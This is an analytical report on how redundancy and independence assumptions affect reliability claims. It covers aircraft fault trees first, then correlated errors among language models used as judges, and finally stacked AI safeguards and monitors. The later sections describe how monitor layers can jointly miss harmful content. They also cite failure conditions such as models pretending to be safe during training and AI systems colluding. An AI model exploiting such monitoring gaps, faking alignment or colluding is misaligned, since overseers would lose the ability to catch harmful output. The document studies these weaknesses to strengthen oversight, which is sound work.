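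The Certification Management Team wants diversity to address a specific weakness and rejects being "different just for the sake of being different". It accepts that manufacturers may find it hard to write two different specifications for the control laws (the rules that turn the pilot's inputs into movements of the aircraft), and suggests monitoring the behaviour of the whole aircraft in that case.

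The A320's arrangement protects against more kinds of mistake, but four programs cost more to write and check than one, and every change has to be consistent across them. Boeing could concentrate its reviews and tests on a single source program. Knight and Leveson pointed out that almost none of the university experiments had compared several programs with one program given the same money for extra testing or mathematical verification. The experiments therefore can't show which approach leaves fewer dangerous mistakes in an aircraft.

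## What the calculated number can and cannot show

A fault tree for a catastrophic failure condition supports an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. The analyst knows how often each basic event happens.
2. The tree contains every combination of events that could cause the condition.
3. The events under each AND gate are independent.
4. The probabilities, multiplied and added up, come to less than 10^-9 per flight hour, so the condition is that rare.

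The conclusion follows if the premises are true. But some premises are better supported than others, and an error in one can matter far more than an error in another.

### Failure rates of parts and programs

For ordinary hardware, the failure rates are usually good enough. If a maker runs 100 pumps for 10,000 hours each, a million hours in total, it should see about ten failures at a rate of 10^-5 per hour. That is enough to estimate the rate to within a factor of about two. If both channels failed twice as often as the analyst thought, the calculated probability of losing both would be too low by a factor of four. This could matter for a design close to the limit, but wrongly assuming independence can cause an error of a factor of hundreds or thousands.

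Analysts leave development errors, such as software faults, out of the calculation, so the calculated number covers only random failures. To include software, they would need to measure its failure rate, and two papers from 1993 explain why they can't measure rates as low as aircraft require.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system with a 10^-9 probability of failing on a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure is 10^10 hours, so testers running one copy would wait about 1.1 million years, on average, to see it fail.

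| Copies on test | Expected wait for one failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

The aircraft limit of 10^-9 per hour is ten times less strict, so the waits would be a tenth as long. Testing ten copies would still take over 11,000 years, and Butler and Finelli think testers could rarely afford more than ten copies of such expensive systems. A single failure also gives a poor estimate of the rate. A system with failure rate λ survives T hours with probability exp(−λT), so testers would need about three billion failure-free hours to be 95% confident that the rate is below 10^-9 per hour.

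Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, ask instead what someone should believe after a perfect test. If they start with no opinion about the failure rate and the program runs for t0 hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another t hours is

t0 / (t0 + t)

The program therefore has an even chance of running without failure for as long again as it already has. To have an even chance of running for a billion more hours, it must already have run for a billion. A program that had passed a million hours of testing would have a 1 in 51 chance of completing the 50 million hours of the fleet described earlier without failing.

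Engineers usually have an opinion of a program before they test it, and a short test hardly changes that opinion. Littlewood and Strigini show that after 1,000 hours of testing, someone can believe that a program will probably run for a million hours only if they more or less believed it beforehand.

Testing also finds mistakes that programmers can correct, and Butler and Finelli extrapolated the resulting improvement from data on six programs. One program failed on 98% of inputs after the first correction and on 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to correct 23 mistakes to reach the target, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear. For the other five programs, the wait would range from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

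The waits are so long because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. Each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it reduces the failure rate by less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

Faster computers can shorten testing somewhat. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system that receives one input a month could complete the necessary tests in about 16 days at ten tests per second. But a flight control system receives at least ten inputs per second in normal use, so testing it at that speed saves no time. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) acknowledge in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that cheap computing has since made very long simulated tests feasible. However, the simulation may be unrealistic, or the program that checks the results may be wrong.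 For example, the ground simulations of Ariane 5 left out the function that later failed.

Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Modest targets are much easier to demonstrate. Under British nuclear guidelines in the early 1990s, analysts could not assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, and about 30,000 realistic demands without a failure would support that figure with 95% confidence. Littlewood and Strigini reject the idea that one numerical limit applies to all software, although some readers took that idea from their first paper.

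### Events missing from the tree

On 24 June 1982, a British Airways Boeing 747 flew through volcanic ash over the Indian Ocean and lost power in all four engines. The engines restarted after the aircraft glided down out of the cloud. Nobody had anticipated that ash could cause this, and *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) reports that the industry had considered a quadruple engine failure so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of one as an instrument fault.

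An analyst can also include the right component but be wrong about how it fails. In 2005, a Boeing 777 leaving Perth, Australia, suddenly pitched up because of a faulty accelerometer. The accelerometer had a backup, but Downer explains that the designers had expected a failed unit to put out zero volts. The faulty unit put out a high voltage instead, which the computer did not handle correctly.

Analysts can't calculate the probability of an event they haven't thought of, but they can work out how sure they need to be that nothing important is missing. Littlewood and Strigini recommend separating the probability of failure if an assumption holds from the probability that the assumption holds at all. Suppose an engineer is 99% sure that a tree is complete, and that the true rate would be 10^-6 per hour if it weren't. The rate the engineer should expect is

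0.99 × 10^-9 + 0.01 × 10^-6 ≈ 1.1 × 10^-8

or 11 times the target, and over nine-tenths of it comes from the doubt about the tree. Making the pumps more reliable would hardly change it. The engineer would have to be 99.9% sure to bring the doubt's contribution down to 10^-9, and that confidence has to come from somewhere other than the tree.

### Independence and the joint failure rate

Butler and Finelli accept independence as a reasonable assumption for random hardware failures if the computers have separate housings and power supplies and enough shielding, but they describe it as "not provable or testable". They don't consider it reasonable for separately written programs.

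They show how much depends on it with three programs that vote. Each program gives a wrong answer on one execution in a million, and each runs 3,600 times an hour. If the programs fail independently, the probability that at least two are wrong on the same execution is about

3 × (10^-6)² = 3 × 10^-12

which is 1.1 × 10^-8 per hour. Without independence, the same three failure rates are compatible with anything from zero to about 1 in 100 per hour.

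So why not measure how often the programs fail together? Let E1, E2 and E3 be wrong answers from the three programs on the same execution. The exact probability that the vote fails is

P(E1 and E2) + P(E1 and E3) + P(E2 and E3) − 2 × P(E1 and E2 and E3)

The vote fails whenever any two programs are wrong at the same time, so no pair can fail together more often than the whole system fails. If the system must fail less than once in a billion hours, every pair must also fail together less often than that. Testing a pair to show this takes about as long as testing the whole system, which multiplying the separate failure rates was supposed to avoid.

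A long test without joint failures can also mislead. Butler and Finelli imagine programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. A test lasting 100 years would have a 92% chance of showing no joint failure. An engineer who took the absence of joint failures as evidence of independence would calculate a system failure rate of 3 × 10^-10 per hour, more than 300 times too low.

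Evidence from other projects has the same limit. Knight and Leveson could reject independence because their students' programs failed often enough to count the coincident failures. An experiment with much more reliable programs would probably record no coincident failures, which would leave the question of independence open. Butler and Finelli conclude that, for extremely reliable software, experiments can disprove a model of joint failure but never confirm it.

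### Downer's explanation of airline safety

If the premises are this hard to establish, something else must explain why airliners are safe. John Downer, a sociologist of technology, has worked on this problem since the 2000s. In a 2009 paper, he points out that redundancy makes a system more reliable and also lets engineers demonstrate a level of reliability that no laboratory test could show.

Downer (2017) argues in *The Aviation Paradox* that tests and models can't justify such numbers, yet airliners in service seem to be about as reliable as the numbers predict. Downer suggests this is because regulators use a process that is "actuarial more than it is predictive", in which they mainly look at how earlier aircraft performed and check that the changes won't make the new one worse.

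According to Downer, this works because manufacturers change their designs slowly, airlines accumulate huge numbers of flights, and investigators use accidents to correct the designs. Manufacturers waited to adopt fly-by-wire controls and composite materials until military aircraft had used them for decades, even though both promised large fuel savings. Two de Havilland Comets broke up in 1953 and 1954 after cracks started at the corners of their rectangular windows, a problem that pressure tests had not revealed. Airliners have oval windows as a result.

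Downer's contrasting case is Concorde, which departed from the usual design in almost every respect. It had one fatal crash in about 50,000 flights, a rate Downer considers an order of magnitude worse than that of conventional airliners. The comparison is suggestive, but a single crash is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 1 in 9,000 and 1 in 2 million flights, so Concorde could have been as safe as other airliners but unlucky.

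Service records are also weaker evidence than the paradox suggests. Over the example fleet's 50 million hours, a failure condition at the 10^-9 limit would probably never occur, and neither would one ten times as likely. With a hundred conditions at each rate, the expected totals would be 5 and 50 occurrences, which are easy to tell apart. A good record can therefore show that an aircraft's systems are about as safe overall as the regulators intended, but not that the analyst was right to multiply probabilities at any particular AND gate. This favours Downer's explanation, since careful design and long experience could produce a good total even if many individual calculations were wrong.

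Relying on experience also has a weakness, because someone has to judge whether the new design is similar enough to the old one. If a development method has succeeded on all n of its previous projects, Littlewood and Strigini put the probability that it succeeds again at (n + 1)/(n + 2), assuming no prior opinion. After ten successes, the chance of failure is still 1 in 12. Downer could reply that a new airliner isn't a fresh trial because it is mostly the old one. That is fair for a wing or a hydraulic pump, but Littlewood and Strigini say that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity for software.

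The 737 MAX is a difficult case for anyone who trusts stable designs. The 737 had been in service for decades, and MCAS was a small addition compared with Concorde's novelties, but Boeing's usual assumptions about pilots didn't hold for MCAS. Downer acknowledges that even modest changes sometimes have disastrous effects.

Past reliability is also a poor guide if the quality of manufacture or maintenance changes, even when the design stays the same. In January 2024, a panel blew out of the fuselage of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 as it climbed out of Portland. In *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer treats the simple, preventable error behind the accident as an ominous anomaly.

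In *Rational Accidents* (2023), Downer extends the argument to other technologies that society can't afford to let fail, such as nuclear reactors and deep-sea drilling platforms. Even the most rigorous assessment can contain errors that nobody could detect beforehand, because tests and models have limits. Airlines eventually expose many of these errors by flying thousands of similar aircraft. Reactors are too few and too varied to provide the same evidence, so Downer doesn't think aviation's success is a good reason to trust the reliability calculated for reactors.

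### What the FAA claims for its numbers

The FAA's circular provides the probability values "solely for use in evaluating 'statistically controllable' hazard contributors", not as accident-rate goals. The FAA intends numerical methods to complement engineering and operational judgement, and doesn't treat a calculation alone as sufficient proof.

The FAA also lists independence among the assumptions that applicants have to justify, along with failure rates and exposure times. If an applicant can't validate an assumption that matters to the result, it should add conservatism or show that the conclusion holds despite the uncertainty. The earlier examples suggest that applicants can rarely show this for independence, because a small probability of a shared cause can dominate the result.

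The FAA's guidance already includes part of Downer's explanation. For a simple, conventional installation, the FAA may accept on engineering judgement alone that a catastrophic condition is extremely improbable. The channels' independence and the technology's service record support that judgement. The FAA may do the same for a complex system whose design and use closely match those of a system already shown to comply.

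The calculated number therefore means that, if the tree is complete and the failures are independent, random failures should cause the condition less than about once in a billion hours. Applicants have to support those two assumptions with common-mode analysis, development assurance and experience, and the FAA has no formula for combining that evidence with the number. Littlewood and Strigini considered how to combine test results mathematically with a good development record, and concluded that doing so would increase confidence, but by far too little to support a figure of 10^-9.

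### Uses that need less accuracy

A fault tree is useful for finding weak points even if nobody trusts the probability calculated from it. Analysts can use its algebra, without any failure rates, to identify single events that could cause a catastrophe. The FAA suggests using fault trees to direct the search for obscure failures, such as an intermittent short circuit that lets a bad signal get past its monitor.

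The calculated number is also fairly safe to use for setting inspection intervals. If the failure rate is wrong by a factor of two, the interval is wrong only by the same factor. Mechanics learn from the inspections how often the part has failed, and the maker can correct the estimate. The FAA lets applicants start with cautious assumptions about a new system and lengthen the intervals once service data justify it.

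Comparing designs is riskier. If two designs share omissions, the errors may roughly cancel, but Downer gives an example in which they don't. In it, an aeroplane can fly on one engine, each engine has a one in ten chance of failing on a flight, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft.

| | Two engines | Four engines |
|---|---|---|
| All engines fail, by the product rule | 1% | 0.01% |
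| All engines fail or at least one explodes | 2.8% | 3.9% |

An analyst who left out explosions would think that four engines were a hundred times safer than two, when they are actually more dangerous.

The product rule also does not account for diversity in design. If their failure rates are the same, two identical pumps and two pumps of different designs have the same calculated probability of both failing. Adding a third identical pump therefore appears to help much more than making the second one different. This comparison can mislead a designer who is trying to protect against shared causes of failure.

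### Where critics and regulators disagree

On hardware, the dispute is mostly about how to describe the practice. Downer notes that critics rarely object to redundancy itself, only to how engineers use it in calculations, and the FAA agrees that the calculation isn't enough. The description matters in practice for a radically new design, which has no service record to make up for a doubtful premise. Downer thinks regulators should have refused to certify Concorde for this reason. The FAA would ask for more conservatism for such a design, but it doesn't say how much.

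Butler and Finelli saw two unappealing options for software: relax the reliability requirement to a level that tests can reach, or give up measuring reliability by experiment. Aircraft certification follows the second option and relies on development assurance instead. Littlewood and Strigini object that it is unreasonable to exempt software from numerical requirements when engineers assess other risks numerically. They would prefer to limit how much safety depends on complex software, for example by adding separate, simpler protection.

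In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini complained that some people were citing their work to defend the existing rules, arguing that nobody could demonstrate 10^-9 anyway. They thought that an honestly estimated probability would sometimes show that engineers have limited grounds for confidence in a system before it enters service. Society could then decide whether to accept that risk, at least for the system's first years, or not use the system. Under the current rules, the authorities make a similar judgement without a number when they accept a maker's reasons for not protecting against a possible development error.

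## How often AI models make the same mistakes

Researchers can directly count how often AI models fail together, because the models get enough test questions wrong. Hardly anyone can do this for aircraft channels, which fail too rarely. Most of the AI work is on language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and power chatbots.

The counts matter because developers now routinely use one model to check another. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) notes that models grade other models' answers, filter training text and monitor systems already in use. Some developers also poll a panel of models and take the majority answer. If the models erred independently, a panel of reasonably good models would be far more reliable than any single member.

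### Agreement on wrong answers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They used answers from 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard, and from 71 models to 14,042 questions on HELM, Stanford's leaderboard. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong option on the questions both got wrong.

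Each HELM question has three wrong options, so two models that both answered wrongly would agree a third of the time if they chose at random. The average pair agreed 60% of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, the average pair agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

This measures common-mode failure because it counts how often two models are wrong in the same way when both are wrong. The score doesn't depend on how often both are wrong, so two excellent models that are both wrong only once, in the same way, would score 100%.

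Random choice is also a weak baseline, since some wrong options are more tempting than others. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) reports a small exploratory check using a baseline that kept each model's own preferences among the answer letters. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, from rival companies, both missed the same 14 of 46 graduate-level science questions. They chose the same wrong option on 10 of those 14, compared with about 5 predicted by the baseline. With Claude Opus 4.7, the figure was 6 out of 12, which could be chance.

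More accurate models agreed on more of their errors. On HELM, Kim and colleagues found that two models each one standard deviation above average in accuracy agreed on their errors about 13.5 percentage points more often than two average models. A shared developer added only 2.2 points. On the Hugging Face questions, the same difference in accuracy added 5 points, a shared developer added 6.6, and a shared base architecture added 7.6.

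Goel, Struber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Their measure of similarity corrects for accuracy and uses the probability that each model gives to every option, so it detects similarities that don't show in the final answers. They found that when models are used for oversight, a model acting as a judge favours models that resemble it, and training a strong model on a weaker model's labels works less well if the two are alike.

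When an AI model judges another model's answers using its own as the answer key, it marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it made the same mistake. Kim and colleagues found that judges used in this way overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same developer.

### Nine judges with about two votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven developers on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to decide whether the second sentence in each pair followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli took their majority label as correct. Individually, the models were wrong on 28% to 36% of the pairs.

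All nine judges were wrong on 51 items. Kohli expected fewer than one such item if the judges erred independently, and multiplying their error rates gives an expected count of 0.04. All nine were right on 290 items, compared with the 29 expected under independence.

To express this as a number of votes, Kohli used a formula from survey statistics. If k judges make independent errors with variance σ², the variance of their average error is σ²/k. If every pair of judges has an error correlation of r, the variance is σ²(1 + (k − 1)r)/k. The effective number of votes is the number of independent judges that would give the same variance:

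n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The nine-judge panel's majority answer was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. A simulated panel with the same error patterns but independent errors reached about 94%. When all nine real judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, so unanimity is much weaker evidence than it looks.

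Changing the prompt's wording made almost no difference, and asking the judges to reason step by step lowered the effective number of votes to 1.94. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation, except for one unstable method that recovered more on one dataset but made results worse on another.

Across three datasets, Kohli estimated that human panels had 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the models. Kohli calculated the human figure by drawing ten labels per item from the pooled answers, which treats the annotators as interchangeable. The comparison also somewhat favours people, because the human majority's answer is counted as correct. If the models share a defensible reading that most annotators didn't choose, it counts as a shared error.

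The gap also appears in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. By Kohli's formula, the three models are equivalent to 1.2 independent votes. Some of that correlation arises because almost everyone gets surprising events wrong, but this also raises the correlation between human forecasters.

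Letting models discuss a question can make them agree without making them more accurate. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) had teams of up to 30 copies of a model estimate quantities that can only be guessed roughly. Averaging 30 answers reduced the error by a median of 1.7%. If the copies' errors had been independent and had no common bias on any question, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%. Three rounds of debate shrank the spread of answers within a team by 93% but left the shared error unchanged.

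### Questions that every model gets wrong

A system that needs only one model in a group to be right fails when every model is wrong. The share of test items on which this happens is called the all-wrong rate. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured this rate for 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%. Because there were so few such problems, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 3.0% to 8.1%.

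Chen uses β for the all-wrong rate, which is a fraction of all questions, whereas the beta factor is a fraction of one channel's failures. A closer equivalent of the beta factor is the fraction of one model's errors on which every other model was also wrong. The best model in Chen's pool was wrong on 16.4% of the questions, and the other 66 models were also wrong on about a third of those (5.2/16.4).

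Chen also tried to predict how often all the models would get the same problem wrong, based on how often each pair failed together. The standard statistical model for this predicted 2.1% of problems, or about 7. The observed rate was about 2.5 times as high, with a 90% interval of 1.7 to 3.4 times.

Data on pairs can't settle the question, as a three-channel example adapted from Chen's proof makes clear. Divide the questions into four equal groups and suppose that channels A, B and C fail in one of these two patterns:

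| Group of questions | Wrong in pattern 1 | Wrong in pattern 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter | None | A |
| Second quarter | A and B | B |
| Third quarter | A and C | C |
| Last quarter | B and C | A, B and C |

In both patterns, each channel is wrong on 50% of the questions and each pair is wrong together on 25%. The product rule also gives 25% for each pair, so every pairwise correlation is zero and Kohli's formula gives three full votes. But all three channels are wrong together on none of the questions in pattern 1 and on 25% in pattern 2, while the product rule gives 12.5%.

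A majority vote does the opposite, failing on 75% of questions in pattern 1 and 25% in pattern 2. Someone who knew only the pairwise correlations couldn't tell which pattern applied or whether to use a vote. For the same reason, nuclear engineers add a parameter for each larger group of channels.

The all-wrong rate also depends heavily on the kind of test:

| Chen's test | Models | Questions all models got wrong | All-wrong rate |
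|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 67 | 17 of 330 | 5.2% |
| Hard programming problems | 18 | 5 of 63 | 7.9% |
| Graduate-level science, multiple choice | 52 | 0 of 130 | 0% |
| Graduate-level science, no options given | 18 | 10 of 79 | 12.7% |

The last two rows draw on the same set of science questions. If all 52 models guessed at random among four options, they would all be wrong on only about 3 questions in 10 million. A low all-wrong rate on a multiple-choice test is therefore weak evidence that the models know different things. The all-wrong rate for free answers, which five AI judges graded, ranges from 3.8% to 24.1% depending on how many judges had to accept an answer for it to count as correct.

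### Error rates and correlation

Pairing models from different developers seems an obvious way to avoid shared mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 models from five families. Two models each judged whether a claim was true, and the researchers counted false agreements, in which both accepted the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates p1 and p2, and their errors have correlation r, the rate of false agreement is

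p1 × p2 + r × √(p1(1 − p1) × p2(1 − p2))

The first term is the product rule, and the second is the covariance that the product rule leaves out.

The researchers read most of the verdicts with probes, which are simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity instead of its written answer. With one type of probe, choosing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

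Suppose both models accept 20% of false claims. The rate of false agreement is then 4% + r × 16%, so lowering r from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces it from 9.8% to 8.2%. If the partner from the other family accepts 25% of false claims instead, the rate is 9.5%, and most of the benefit is lost. At error rates like these, using a more accurate checker can reduce false agreement as much as using a less similar one.

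Correlation accounts for a larger share of false agreements when errors are rare. If each model accepts one false claim in 1,000 and r is still 0.26, the product term is one in a million and the covariance term is about 260 in a million, so almost all false agreements come from correlation. For two equally reliable channels that rarely fail, r nearly equals the beta factor.

Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to prove, without knowing the right answers, that models share some errors. They gave the models pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. One claim in each pair must be false, so two models that accept both claims share an error.

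Counting contradictions gives only a minimum, because two models can also both accept the false claim and reject the true one, which looks the same as both being right. On three of the datasets, between 8% and 37% of the claims that two models both accepted in their written verdicts were false, but the contradictions alone proved only 2% to 11% to be false. A model trained to be consistent would contradict itself less, so the method would detect even fewer of its errors.

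### Suspected causes

Models could share mistakes because they learned from much of the same text, or because one developer trained a model on another model's outputs. An error in the test's answer key could also make models appear to share a mistake, since every model that answers correctly is marked wrong.

Wrong answer keys don't explain most of the correlation. In the estimation experiment by Fortuna and Bertalanič, errors on the same question had a correlation of 0.60 to 0.69 between different models, even after the researchers removed a general tendency to guess too close to a million. An audit flagged 5.5% of the questions as possibly having a wrong key, and leaving them out changed the shared error by only 5.3%. Ambiguity isn't the main explanation for Kohli's result either, because the nine judges still had only 2.67 effective votes on items where at least 80% of people agreed.

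Bad questions matter much more for the all-wrong rate, because only a handful of questions count toward it. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions that legal experts had checked. Of the five questions that all the models missed, one referred to a document that the models hadn't received, one was ambiguous, and one depended on a point that legal scholars dispute. The other two had "both" or "none" as the correct option, which models tend to avoid.

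Chen doesn't report a similar check of the 17 mathematics problems. If ten of them had wrong answer keys, the remaining seven would be about the number predicted from the pairwise data, although removing the ten would lower that prediction too. The evidence for a 2.5-fold excess is therefore weaker than the evidence that models' errors are correlated.

The way researchers run a test can also create correlation. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found that one model's errors on different questions were correlated only when the questions shared a random seed or a set of worked examples. Across 24 models, the largest pattern beyond overall skill was a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on a single small model. Ding found that GPT-4.1 and a smaller version of it chose option D about 15% of the time, regardless of which answer was listed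 there. Letter preferences can't explain correlated errors in free-form mathematics or numerical estimates.

Common ancestry can lead models to make the same mistakes, but it does not seem to be the main cause. If it were, models from one developer should be much more alike than models from different ones. Two Meta models in the study by Kim and colleagues, one apparently built from the other's language model, did give the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions both missed. But the three most correlated pairs on Kohli's panel each combined models from different developers, and Fortuna and Bertalanič could not detect a family effect. Manrique and colleagues found that models grouped by ability more than by maker, with Claude Opus closer to Gemini than to Claude Sonnet.

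A developer's name doesn't reliably show whether two models are related, though, because companies seldom publish whose outputs they trained on. A model from Google and one from the company Writer have no publicly stated connection, yet when both were wrong, they gave the same answer 99.9% of the time. These comparisons therefore can't rule out that training on rivals' outputs contributes to the correlation across companies.

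Shared training text is a plausible explanation for much of the rest, but there is little direct evidence for it. To test this, researchers would have to train otherwise similar models on different text and compare their mistakes, which would be expensive. Kohli found that item difficulty explained only 7% to 14% of the panel's lost accuracy on the main dataset. However, Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, and questions that are easy for people can be hard for language models. In Eckhardt and Lee's theory of software failures, difficulty depends on the population that writes the programs. If models learn from the same text, the gaps in that text make the same questions hard for all of them, so shared training and shared difficulty may largely be the same cause.

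Some evidence suggests that developers can find models whose errors are less correlated without knowing what causes the correlation. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models by compressing their answers to open-ended prompts. Two texts with similar patterns compress better together than apart. Pairs of models whose texts had less in common shared fewer wrong answers on ten other sets of tests, after controlling for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The correlation was modest (−0.22). When groups of five models answered by majority vote, those chosen for diversity gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than other equally capable groups.

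### From test questions to rare failures

Nearly all these studies use questions with a short, checkable answer, and the models get from several percent to more than half of them wrong. A safeguard, meaning a measure to stop an AI system from causing harm, may instead have to catch a rare harmful request that someone has disguised. None of these experiments let an attacker look for questions that every model would get wrong, so their averages could be much too optimistic for safeguards under attack.

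The models are also older than the strongest ones in use in late 2026. Chen left out versions designed to reason at length, and the best model in the pool solved only 83.6% of the mathematics problems. With stronger models, there would presumably be fewer problems that every model gets wrong. But more accurate models tend to agree more when they are wrong, so a lower error rate doesn't imply more independent errors.

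Nobody knows whether the correlations hold for rare errors. In Kohli's four tests, the panel's accuracy ranged from 72% to 93%, and the correlation stayed between 0.33 and 0.44 with no clear trend. If two models each failed once in 10,000 cases, with a correlation of 0.3, they would fail together about 3 times in 100,000 cases. Researchers would then need roughly 330,000 labelled cases to see ten shared failures, or a billion if the models failed independently.

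## What shared causes mean for stacked AI safeguards

AI developers stack safeguards because no single one is reliable enough. If a harmful request succeeds only when every layer misses it, a fault tree would join the layers with an AND gate, and multiplying their miss rates would give a small probability of failure. As with aircraft systems, that probability is valid only if the layers fail independently.

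### How developers layer their safeguards

In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model it had broadly deployed until then. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes these main layers:

| Layer | What it does |
|---|---|
| Refusal training | Teaches the model itself to turn down harmful requests |
| Misuse monitor, first tier | Fast classifiers flag conversations about biological, chemical or cyber risks; some read the model's internal activity instead of its text |
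| Misuse monitor, second tier | A separate model compares flagged content with a list of threats and can block it |
| Misalignment monitor | Checks an agent's reasoning and actions for signs that it is exceeding its instructions, and can pause it |
| Account enforcement | Restricts or bans accounts that show a risky pattern |
| Trusted access | Reserves the most sensitive capabilities for vetted users |

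This is less redundant than it looks. For a harmful answer to reach a user, the model has to comply with the request (R) and the misuse monitor has to let the answer through. The monitor lets it through if the first tier flags nothing (F) or the second tier wrongly clears what the first tier flagged (S). The fault tree therefore reads

R(F + S)

If each tier misses 5% of the harmful content it receives, the whole monitor misses 9.75%, nearly twice the rate of either tier. The second tier is useful because it avoids blocking harmless conversations on the same topics, but it can't catch anything the first tier missed. Account enforcement also relies partly on what the monitors flag, so a harmful request they miss may never count against the account.

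Anthropic (2026) released one model in two configurations. Claude Fable 5, for general use, has additional safeguards that block high-risk tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5, for a small group of users, has some of those safeguards lifted. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable 5 automatically passes some risky requests to a less capable model. Like a simple backup in an aircraft, this handoff can limit the harm even if the second model answers, but only if the safeguards recognise the request as risky.

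OpenAI tries to make its safeguards less alike, though its account of them doesn't claim that the layers are independent. It trains the model's biology refusals separately from its classifiers "to decorrelate our safeguards". It tests the model without the other safeguards, tests the misuse monitor, and has people and automated attackers try to get past the whole stack. Four private organisations looked for jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) and found none that met OpenAI's severity criteria.

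Tests of the whole stack are the best of this evidence because their results already reflect any correlation between the layers. But they don't show how much each layer contributes. To show that, OpenAI would need to report how often the monitor misses requests that the model has failed to refuse, which is P(B given A) in the earlier sections. OpenAI's description of its safeguards doesn't give this figure, but the company may well have the data to estimate it, because the outside testers could see which stage had blocked each attempt.

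### Ten layers that fail together

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques that each fail one time in ten. If the failures are independent, the probability that all ten fail together is 10^-10. If they are perfectly correlated, the probability is 0.1, and nine of the techniques add nothing. A single technique that failed one time in a hundred would then fail a tenth as often as the whole stack.

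To see where real techniques fall between these extremes, they examined seven methods for making a model's own behaviour safe:

- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model towards answers that people rate highly.
- Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) has another AI do the rating, based on written rules.
- Weak-to-strong generalisation uses a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model.
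- In debate, two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge.
- In iterated amplification, a person splits hard tasks into easier ones for weaker AIs, and the results train a stronger AI.
- Representation engineering finds and alters the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty.
- Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals.

For each method, they judged whether seven conditions would give it a non-negligible chance of failing. Their table, rearranged by condition, looks like this:

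| Condition | Methods that could fail | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can't or won't accept the method's cost | Scientist AI, iterated amplification | Debate |
| AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Models start pretending to be safe early in training | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | |
| AI systems collude with each other | RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
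| Training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, causes broad misbehaviour | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Judging a task is not much easier than doing it | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Good behaviour in training carries over to new situations in dangerous ways | All except Scientist AI | |

RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation are cheap and fit the way developers already train models, but they share almost all their weaknesses. According to this table, every condition that could defeat RLHF could also defeat RLAIF, so adding RLAIF to RLHF does not protect against any of those conditions. Debate and representation engineering share only one definite weakness, dangerous generalisation. Dung and Mai therefore recommend research on combining them, although nobody has shown that debate works in a leading general-purpose model.

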